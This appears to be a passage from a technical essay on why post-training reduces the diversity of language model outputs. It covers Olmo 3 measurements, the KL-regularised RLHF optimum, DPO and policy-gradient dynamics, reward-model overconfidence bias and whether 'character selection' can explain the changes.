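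The Instruct models started SFT from the Think SFT model, not from the base model, so the table isn't a controlled comparison of the two SFT datasets. The Think SFT model had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and Instruct SFT raised that to 62%. This suggests that SFT on broader data can partly undo the effect of narrow data, but nobody knows how much diversity the Instruct data would have preserved if SFT had started from the base model.

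The averages also cover tasks with very different results. In the Instruct models, DPO removed 53% of the base model's diversity on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and 63% on predicting the output of short programs. It removed only 9% on story-writing, because SFT had already removed 49%. On grade-school mathematics, DPO increased diversity by 21%, and RLVR then removed 37%.

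The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. This is weak evidence that RLVR is nearly harmless to diversity, because most of these models had improved very little, and training that hardly changes a model's answers will preserve their variety. They solved between 50% and 61% of the grade-school mathematics problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. The kind of reward also mattered. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

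### From three or four kinds of answer to two

Karouzos and colleagues also used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of output a set contains. They put the similarity of every pair of outputs into a matrix, divided it by the number of outputs, and computed

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the matrix's eigenvalues, which sum to one. The expression in brackets is an entropy. If all 16 outputs are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If the outputs form two unrelated groups of eight identical texts, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 2. If all 16 are unrelated, the score is 16.

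On average the score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished assistants. For stories it fell from 6.9 to 2.6, and for grade-school mathematics from 2.1 to 1.3 in the Think models. The score uses the same vectors as the semantic measure, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it shows the size of the loss more clearly.

On the story prompts, the Think models' lexical diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their semantic diversity score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of that rise may be because the assistants repeat themselves less, since repetition lowers a count of distinct phrases and base models often repeat themselves. The assistants' stories also contradicted one another about as often as the base model's did, so their details still differed even though the embedding network placed the stories much closer together.

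The assistants' stories were more alike, but a GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. Some of the lost variety was presumably bad writing.

### Removing wrong answers or narrowing the right ones?

Training can reduce diversity by removing wrong answers, which is desirable, or by narrowing the range of correct ones. To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues chose six tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured each model's semantic diversity over all 16 answers and again over only the correct ones, because removing errors can't explain a drop in diversity among correct answers.

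The table gives their averages for the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column divides the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
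| Grade-school mathematics | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval was among programs that didn't work, while on IFEval nearly all of it was among responses that met the constraints. The other tasks fall in between.

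Karouzos and colleagues themselves report 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. Most of these are close to the shares in the table, but 38% for MBPP is hard to reconcile with the averages. It may be the share due to removing wrong answers, since 38% and 62% add up to 100%. A separate measure of structural variety among correct programs also points to real narrowing on MBPP. It fell from 0.93 to 0.69 on MBPP and stayed at 0.59 on HumanEval.

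The method probably underestimates narrowing on hard tasks. It can compare correct answers only on problems where a model produced at least two, and only 18% of the base model's HumanEval programs worked. The base model's correct answers therefore come mostly from the easier problems, which may allow fewer different solutions.

Narrowing among correct answers makes repeated sampling less useful. On grade-school mathematics, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. It raised the final Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%. Most of this difference is because the Think model was usually right the first time. But among models with the same accuracy, those with more varied correct answers gained more from this method.

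### Does reasoning before the answer cause the collapse?

The Think models differ from the Instruct models in both data and format, since they reason before they answer. Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the reasoning itself makes the answers more alike by inserting an empty reasoning section, which made the Think models answer at once. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the collapse is in the weights.

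The paper's figures support this for most tasks but not for summarisation. On Reddit posts, the final Think model's semantic diversity rose from 0.161 with reasoning to 0.323 without it, close to the base model's 0.353. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also became much worse. The share of news summaries that the judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 98% to 50%, so some of the recovered diversity may consist of bad summaries.

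On most other tasks, removing the reasoning had little effect on diversity or reduced it. In grade-school mathematics, for example, diversity went from 0.051 to 0.052, although accuracy fell by 18 points. Reasoning seems to make these models more reliable, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason their answers are alike.

### Evidence from other models

Olmo 3 is one family, and all 13 models are fairly small, but other researchers have found less variety in many assistants. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported very similar outputs across a wide range of model families and sizes. West and Potts (2025) found that base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity, which fits janus's early results. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* also found less diversity in aligned models than in non-aligned ones when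 the models stood in for groups of people on tasks such as associating words with colours.

Different developers' models might be alike partly because they are trained on one another's outputs. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short overview on the writer Gwern's website, suggests that training on text from ChatGPT passes on its lack of diversity, even to models that have had no RLHF of their own.

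### How much is preference training responsible for?

Preference training causes some of the loss, but a model can lose most of its variety without it. The Olmo Think models had lost 62% of their variety before DPO began. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), Dang and colleagues found a similar pattern in models fine-tuned on reasoning tasks. During SFT, pass@1 improved while pass@k quickly got worse, and later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k.

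The SFT data seems to matter a great deal. Karouzos and colleagues could only compare datasets that Olmo's developers had already used, but other researchers have varied the data deliberately. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on synthetic text from several sources reduced the collapse compared with using a single source. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Olmo 3 7B on different selections from the same pool of worked solutions, one varied and one uniform, and then gave both copies identical reinforcement learning. On kinds of problem absent from SFT, the share of problems solved within eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher for the copy trained on varied data. That copy solved 1,133 problems that the other missed, while the reverse was true of only 53. The experiment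 measured the range of problems solved, not the variety of answers, but it shows that a difference created by SFT can survive reinforcement learning.

SFT, DPO and RLHF can each narrow a model when the training data is completely one-sided. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. They used SFT on three models, DPO on one of them and RLHF on another. With every method, the favoured side came to dominate the models' ordinary answers, even on topics left out of training. The models also got worse at taking the other side when told to. With SFT, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all the test questions well before the end of the first pass through the data.

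Preference training still causes its own loss of diversity. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made output substantially less diverse than that of the SFT model it started from. In the Olmo Instruct models, DPO removed more than a third of the diversity that remained after SFT. In the Think models it removed only about a tenth of what remained, possibly because SFT had already made their answers so similar. The size of the loss therefore depends on the state of the model when preference training begins.

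Some of the loss that appears during SFT may also come indirectly from preference training or RLVR. Developers often take SFT data from finished assistants, as Olmo's did, and a model trained to imitate an assistant whose outputs vary little will probably vary little itself. Separating this inherited loss from the loss that SFT itself causes would require SFT on varied text written by people, followed by preference training, and comparing the model with the base model after each step. The Olmo results can't separate them, because the developers trained those models largely on other models' text.

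## Why does preference training concentrate probability?

Preference training rewards good responses but not variety. Suppose 51% of raters prefer one of two answers to a question. Xiao, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that a model that maximised only average reward would give that answer every time, because the other answer would lower the average. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to favour a single answer, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure. How much variety remains depends on the strength of the penalty relative to the differences in reward.

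### The optimum of the RLHF objective

For a given prompt, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the reference model's probability for response $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability under the model in training, and $R(y)$ the reward. RLHF looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

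$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, rearrange this formula to get $R(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$ and substitute it into $J$. The terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. RLHF therefore pulls the model towards one target distribution, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also explains. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. Defenders of character selection can cite this as support.

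If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards are 0.1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.05, then maximizing $J$ multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. This moves the split from 50/50 to about 88/12 and raises $J$ from 0.050 to 0.072. If the model always gave the better answer, $J$ would be 0.065, because the added penalty would exceed the added reward.

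Developers compute $J$ on a set of training prompts, so the formula gives the best distribution only for prompts in that set. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so changes learned on some prompts usually carry over to others. Whether a cause predicts narrowing on all prompts depends on whether what the model learns from it is general or specific to a prompt.

### Weak penalties and small differences in reward

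GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what this target looks like at the settings that developers use. They compared any two responses under the optimum:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The ratio of two responses' probabilities depends exponentially on the difference in their rewards, and a small $\beta$ magnifies the effect. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value. With that $\beta$, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio in favor of the better response by $e^{100}$, which is more than $10^{43}$. The target distribution then puts almost all its probability on one response, even if the other was nearly as good.

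Some researchers instead blame the direction of the KL divergence. The usual "reverse" form averages over the model's own outputs, and many people describe it as mode-seeking, meaning that it leads a model to fit one peak of a distribution and miss the rest. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity in reasoning models to this tendency, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls the divergence a neglected factor. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the intuition comes from fitting a simple curve, such as a single bell curve, to a distribution with several peaks. If the target distribution has several peaks, a flexible model can match all of them under either direction.

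They also worked out the optimum when the penalty itself uses the "forward" form, which averages over the reference model's outputs. It is a different formula, but it concentrates too. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the share left for all responses other than the best is at most $\beta$ times their original share, divided by the smallest reward gap. Applying both formulas to the example above gives these shares for the slightly worse answer, which started at 50%:

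| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 5% |
| 0.001 | effectively zero | 0.5% |

The direction of the penalty matters, but a forward penalty only slows the collapse. The direction may matter more in practice than at the optimum, because real training stops before reaching the target and the two penalties could approach it differently.

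With a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives a nonzero probability to every response that had one under the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty therefore prevents mode collapse, but a nonzero probability can be as small as $10^{-44}$, and a response that unlikely will almost never be sampled.

$\beta$ also determines which response is more likely at the optimum when the better one is less likely to begin with. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a response with reward 1 has a log probability of −5.95 under the reference model, and a response with reward 0.75 has −4.05. The two are equally likely at the optimum when $\beta$ is about 0.13. At 0.15, the lower-reward response is still about 1.3 times as likely as the other. At 0.10, the higher-reward response is 1.8 times as likely, and at 0.01 it is roughly ten billion times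 as likely. The two have similar probabilities only in a narrow range of $\beta$.

If two responses have the same reward, the second term in the formula is zero and their ratio stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Equal rewards are normal in RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1. GX-Chen and colleagues count the unchanged ratio as a form of collapse because a rare correct answer stays rare. However, the optimum removes the wrong answers without changing the proportions among the correct ones, so the correct answers stay as varied as they were.

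In practice, diversity can fall much less than the optimum suggests. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model, its semantic diversity fell by 12%, from 0.220 to about 0.193, under two standard algorithms, while the number of distinct word sequences rose. A short training run may move a model only a little of the way toward the optimum.

### When the raters and the reference model agree

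Reward gaps of 0.04 or 0.1 may sound artificial, but they correspond to ordinary disagreements. Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}.$$

A 51/49 split among raters therefore corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(51/49)$, about 0.04. If both answers are equally likely under the reference model, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ reproduces the raters' 51/49 split. A weaker penalty amplifies this near tie, to 69/31 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 98/2 at $\beta = 0.01$.

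Xiao, Li and colleagues showed that the model can misrepresent the raters even at $\beta = 1$, because the optimum multiplies their preference probabilities by the reference model's probabilities. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the reward model captures this perfectly, and the reference model already chooses apples 70% of the time. The objective counts the same preference twice, giving products of 0.49 and 0.09, so the optimum chooses apples 84% of the time. Sampling from the original 70/30 split at temperature 0.5 would give the same result.

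Now suppose the reference model gives 99% to one answer and 1% to the other, and 70% of raters prefer the rare one. At $\beta = 1$, the rare answer ends up with 2.3%. Xiao, Li and colleagues call the extreme version of this preference collapse, in which the trained model leaves out a view because the reference model almost never expressed it. They show that using other divergences from the same family doesn't remove the bias. In this example, training doesn't reduce variety, since the distribution becomes slightly less lopsided, but it fails to correct the narrowness already in the reference model.

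They tested how unevenly real reference models distribute probability by sampling two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and comparing their probabilities. One response usually had nearly all the probability in the pair. They suspect that length is the reason, because each extra token multiplies the response's probability by a number below one. If so, the test provides little evidence about minority opinions, since a model could express two opinions equally often overall even if two specific wordings of them differed enormously in probability.

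Replacing the KL penalty with one designed to match the raters' preferences reduced the mismatch between the model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. This supports the claim that the KL penalty distorts preferences, but it doesn't show that the penalty reduces variety. With $\beta = 0.1$, the entropy of Llama-2-7B was slightly higher under the KL penalty than under its replacement.

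This mechanism narrows the distribution where raters and the reference model favor the same responses, but it can widen it where they disagree, even on trained prompts. It would produce general sharpening only if raters systematically agreed with the reference model.

### A preference for typical text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, and that language models give familiar text a high probability. The paper is best known for a prompting method that aims to restore variety, but it also derives how this preference would change the optimum of preference training.

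It splits the reward for a response into the response's real merit and a bonus for being typical:

$$R(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $\alpha$ measures how strongly raters favour typical text. (The paper adds a noise term that is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels.) Put this reward into the optimum, and the bonus contributes a factor of $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, which equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. Multiplying by the $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ already in the formula gives

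$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

If several responses have equal merit, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training sharpens the distribution in the exact sense: it raises their reference probabilities to a power above 1. For example, suppose three equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\alpha/\beta$ is 2. The power is then 3, so the numbers become 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, which renormalise to about 0.89, 0.11 and 0.00. The entropy falls from 1.30 to 0.54 bits. The apples example was a special case with $\alpha/\beta = 1$.

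To check that $\alpha$ is positive, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the response with the higher likelihood under a large base model tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. When the likelihood gap between two responses went from one standard deviation below average to one above, the chance that raters found the first more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates, between 0.46 and 0.49.

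A second test covered five smaller base models and four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the test doesn't control for quality. Raters prefer better-written responses, which may also be more probable. HelpSteer partly shares this problem, since two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or relevance, and either might affect the likelihood score.

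The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because *Verbalized Sampling* fits $\alpha$ to the average log probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log probability of the whole response. For responses of 200 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the first scale is only about 0.003 on the second. The power would then be 1.06 with $\beta = 0.05$, a barely noticeable change, but nearly 4 with $\beta = 0.001$. The likelihoods also came from base models, while RLHF normally starts from an SFT model, which assigns different probabilities to text. So the evidence makes it fairly likely that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much sharpening results.

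Among the proposed causes, typicality bias comes closest to predicting sharpening everywhere. The formula covers only trained prompts, but the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ is the same for all of them. A network that received this reward on many kinds of prompt could learn a general tendency to favour its most likely continuation, which might well carry over to text that no rater saw.

### Losses on the way to the optimum

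Everything so far assumes that training finds the optimum, but GX-Chen and colleagues ran an experiment whose result the optimum can't fully explain. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either "1" or "2" in a set format, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. The optimum would keep the original ratio of 1s to 2s, but across a range of values of $\beta$, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. Most collapsed to 1, which was more likely before training, but not all did. The optimum favours 1 in every run, so it can't explain why any collapsed to 2.

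The concentration may come from how the algorithm updates the model. RLHF and RLVR generally use policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of sampled responses that scored better than average. The amount by which a response beats the average is its advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer has its own logit and that the model writes "1" half the time, "2" 30% of the time and something malformed 20% of the time. If either number earns a reward of 1 and a malformed answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.8 and both numbers have an advantage of 0.2. But the model samples "1" more often, so it reinforces "1" more often. The expected change in a logit is proportional to probability times advantage, which is 0.10 for "1" and 0.06 for "2". The probability of "1" relative to "2" therefore grows, although their rewards are equal. Chance in early sampling can also make "2" the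 more common answer, in which case later updates favour "2".

Researchers who study RLVR have described the same effect in terms of entropy. If an update changes each token's logit by a small step $\eta$ times its advantage $A$, the entropy of the next-token distribution changes by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi,\,A\big).$$

When likely tokens tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. For example, a 70/30 split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Raising the likelier token's logit by 0.5 reduces the entropy to 0.73 bits, while raising the other token's logit by 0.5 increases it to 0.98 bits. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) cites Cui and colleagues (2025) and Liu (2025) as showing that tokens with strongly positive covariance are the main drivers of entropy collapse.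 A competent model's most likely tokens are usually good ones, so most updates narrow the distribution.

The size of the effect is less certain. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) accepts the general approach but argues that Cui and colleagues' estimate of entropy change unreasonably treats different contexts as equivalent. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that under PPO and GRPO, two standard policy-gradient algorithms, entropy often drops early in training and then continues towards zero. The Olmo RL-Zero models kept most of their semantic diversity, perhaps because they trained too little to show this effect.

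The training algorithm also affects how much probability concentrates. PPO limits how far a token's probability can move in one round by capping the ratio of the new probability to the old. If the cap is 1.2, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the updates stop pushing it up, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Raising this cap, known as the clipping threshold, is a common way to slow the loss of entropy. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier work that identifies the clipping threshold, the diversity of the training data, and the number of updates made on old samples as important factors.

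Developers of reasoning models often drop the KL penalty because recent studies found that it made little difference or hindered training. Without it, any mixture of correct answers maximises the reward, so how varied the answers become depends on the path training happens to take.

Most of this evidence comes from RLVR, but the same mechanism should operate in RLHF because RLHF commonly uses PPO. Outputs should narrow first in the contexts where the model sampled its training responses. The narrowing need not spread to other contexts, but it could, since learning a general preference for likely tokens would be one way for the network to fit many such updates at once.

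### Reward models that favour confidence

A separate bias affects how confident the Assistant says it is. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of identical responses and added a random high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a random low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward model they examined and a DPO model they used to rank responses both consistently ranked the high-confidence version higher, even when raters had rejected the response.

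When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, SFT models gave a fairly wide range of scores, while the PPO and DPO models trained from them mostly gave scores near the top. Across six test sets, ordinary PPO generally made answers more accurate but raised the ECE of the stated confidence. Leng and colleagues then retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. PPO with the retrained reward model gave better calibration than PPO with the original, even when both used the same prompts. This is fairly strong evidence that the reward model's bias toward high confidence causes at least part of the overconfidence.

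Experiments on mathematics problems suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make models overconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares a reward for correctness alone with several that also score the model's confidence. Qwen 2.5 (3B) was overconfident after training with the correctness reward but well calibrated after training with rewards based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Two other small models showed similar trends, except in one case where badly formatted answers distorted the results. The Brier score is best when the reported confidence equals the real chance of being right, whereas a model can maximise a correctness reward whatever confidence it reports.

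Leng and colleagues found a bias in stated confidence, which doesn't explain the narrower token probabilities in the GPT-4 graphs. The direct prediction covers only text in which the Assistant expresses confidence or doubt. In such text, the bias spread beyond the trained prompts, since none of the prompts in the ordinary PPO runs asked for a confidence score.

### How DPO treats rejected responses

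DPO uses the same optimum but reaches it by another route. Rearranged, the optimum states that a response's reward is $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus a constant. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the constant cancels, which leaves a loss that developers can compute directly from a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

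where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Only the difference between the two terms matters. If the preferred response falls from a probability of 0.10 to 0.08 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.001, the loss improves, although both have become less likely. The probability they lose goes to responses that the raters never compared.

The loss also keeps falling as the gap widens. If 51% of raters would prefer $y_w$ but the dataset contains only one rater's choice, the data doesn't show that raters would be almost evenly split. An infinite gap fits that single choice best, and the penalty built into DPO can't prevent it. In practice, limited training and the shared weights keep the gap finite.

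Suppressing a rejected response can also sharpen the distribution among the alternatives. After the first token at which two responses differ, the model predicts the rest of the rejected response in contexts that don't occur in the preferred response, so there is no preferred token whose probability training would raise. Suppose three tokens in one such context have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rejected response contains the third. A gradient step that lowers the third token's log probability reduces its logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The first token was twice as likely as the second and is now 2.7 times as likely, though the raters expressed no preference between them.

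This follows from the algebra of a single training step on independent logits, but real networks may behave differently. It predicts narrowing within rejected responses to trained prompts. The narrowing would extend to other text only if the network learned a general rule from many such steps.

### SFT on text from a few sources

SFT involves no reward and no preference for likely text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as minimising the forward KL divergence, which penalises a model for giving too little probability to any output in the target distribution. SFT should therefore preserve variety if the target distribution is varied.

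SFT trains a model to match the responses in its dataset, which may come from very few authors (just two models, in the case of Olmo Think). People might open their answers to a question in a dozen different ways, but if the teacher model opens 95% of its answers with the same phrase, a perfectly trained student gives that phrase a probability of 0.95. If the developer samples the teacher at a low temperature, the student learns the sharpened distribution. In both cases the student is well calibrated to narrow training text.

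SFT of this kind predicts a change towards the teacher's habits on prompts like those in the dataset, and not a uniform sharpening.

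## Could selecting a character produce the same changes?

A defender of character selection can accept all of these mechanisms and still argue that their effect is to choose a speaker. Overconfidence and sameness would then be traits of the speaker that training happened to choose. Whether this argument works depends on how choosing a speaker can change a model's probabilities. A few small calculations with invented numbers make this clearer.

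### Characters as a weighted mixture

Marks and colleagues describe pretraining as teaching the network a distribution over characters. The natural way to write this down is as a weighted average:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c w_c(x)\,p_c(y \mid x).$$

Here $p_c(y \mid x)$ is the probability that character $c$ would give response $y$ in context $x$, and $w_c(x)$ is the probability that $c$ is speaking. The weights depend on the context because the text so far is evidence about the speaker. For instance, people can get some assistants to answer harmful requests by filling the prompt with examples of the Assistant complying. Marks and colleagues interpret those examples as overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything.

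Under pure selection, training changes each character's starting weight but not any $p_c$. This is close to the conditioning view and stricter than the persona selection model as a whole, in which post-training can also refine the Assistant. Pure selection is a good starting point because it makes definite predictions.

Suppose the network can simulate two characters, a careful one that answers A to a question with probability 0.9 and a careless one that does so with probability 0.5. If the two characters have equal weight, the model answers A with probability 0.7. Training that shifts weight towards the careful character raises this probability, but not above 0.9, because an average can't exceed its largest value. A post-trained model that answers A with probability 0.97 must have changed in some other way.

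A third character who always answers A removes this limit, because enough weight on that character can raise the probability of A to any value up to 1. More generally, if for every possible response the repertoire contains a character who always gives it, the right weights can reproduce any distribution of responses. No experimental result could then rule out pure selection.

The claim that character selection explains these changes is testable only if something limits the set of possible characters. One reasonable limit is to count only characters that the base model can already simulate when a prompt describes them. A researcher could then describe the proposed character to the base model and check whether the base model's probabilities match the assistant's.

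Allowing refinement makes the problem worse, because a defender who can also adjust the Assistant's own $p_c$ can fit any result with a single character. Some refinement surely happens. Marks and colleagues cite work that found features specific to post-trained models, though these made up under 1% of the features in one study. Many of them relate to refusals, false information or the chat template's markers. Marks and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether such features extend the Assistant or were learned from scratch.

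### RLHF as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make the best theoretical case for conditioning in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They argue that the objective itself causes the collapse that follows from maximising reward alone, since neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it.

They then reinterpret the KL-penalised version. Suppose the reward $r(y)$ is never positive, so that $e^{r(y)}$ lies between 0 and 1. It can then serve as the probability that response $y$ is acceptable. For example, $r(y)$ might be the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. If $\pi_0$ is the model before training, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of responses, given that they are acceptable:

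$$p(y \mid \text{acceptable}) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{Z}.$$

This is the KL-penalised optimum with $\beta = 1$. Requiring negative rewards does not restrict the result, because subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged. Training the network towards this distribution is a form of variational inference, a standard method of approximating a Bayesian posterior by adjusting a model to be as close to it as possible. The mathematics is not in dispute. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that essentially the same proof justifies variational inference in general.

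Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF works because of its Bayesian part. Reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while a related method that only minimises a divergence from a target distribution, and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes RLHF as conditioning the base model, as a prompt does. If so, an assistant is the base model conditioned on some very informative evidence, which would support the character selection explanation.

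Even without considering characters, the equivalence only describes where training ends up if it converges. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explicit KL penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance, and a model that stops early need not match the posterior. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to approximate it. Most of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs collapsed to a single number although both numbers earned the same reward, which is a failure of approximation.

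The other complication is the size of $\beta$. Korbak and colleagues correctly note that one can absorb it into the reward, but doing so changes the evidence. Dividing the reward by $\beta$ raises the probability of acceptance to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$ that power is 20, so the model behaves as if twenty independent judges had approved the response, when there may have been only one. At $\beta = 0.001$ the power is 1,000. The formula is still Bayes' rule, but it counts the same piece of evidence repeatedly.

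Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary. They acknowledge that it offers little guidance on choosing settings for RLHF, and that it doesn't explain why average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

### Approving a response is not choosing an author

The evidence in this derivation is that a response is acceptable, and it includes nothing about who wrote the response.

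In the example of the careful and careless characters, if raters always accept A but accept B only one time in five, the careful character's responses pass with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and the careless character's with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Bayes' rule then shifts the characters' weights from equal to about 0.61 and 0.39. But raters reject only Bs, whichever character wrote them, so each character's own rate of A also rises among accepted responses.

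| | Weight before | Weight after | Answers A before | Answers A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful character | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Careless character | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Whole model | | | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The model as a whole ends up at 0.92, above the limit of 0.9 for pure selection. Changing only the weights on the characters would have brought it to 0.74. Selection therefore accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and the rest comes from editing what each character says.

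The same split holds in general. Let $a(y)$ be the probability that raters accept response $y$, and let $a_c$ be the average acceptance rate of character $c$. Then, for a fixed prompt,

$$p(y \mid \text{accepted}) = \sum_c \left[\frac{w_c\,a_c}{\sum_k w_k\,a_k}\right]\left[\frac{p_c(y)\,a(y)}{a_c}\right].$$

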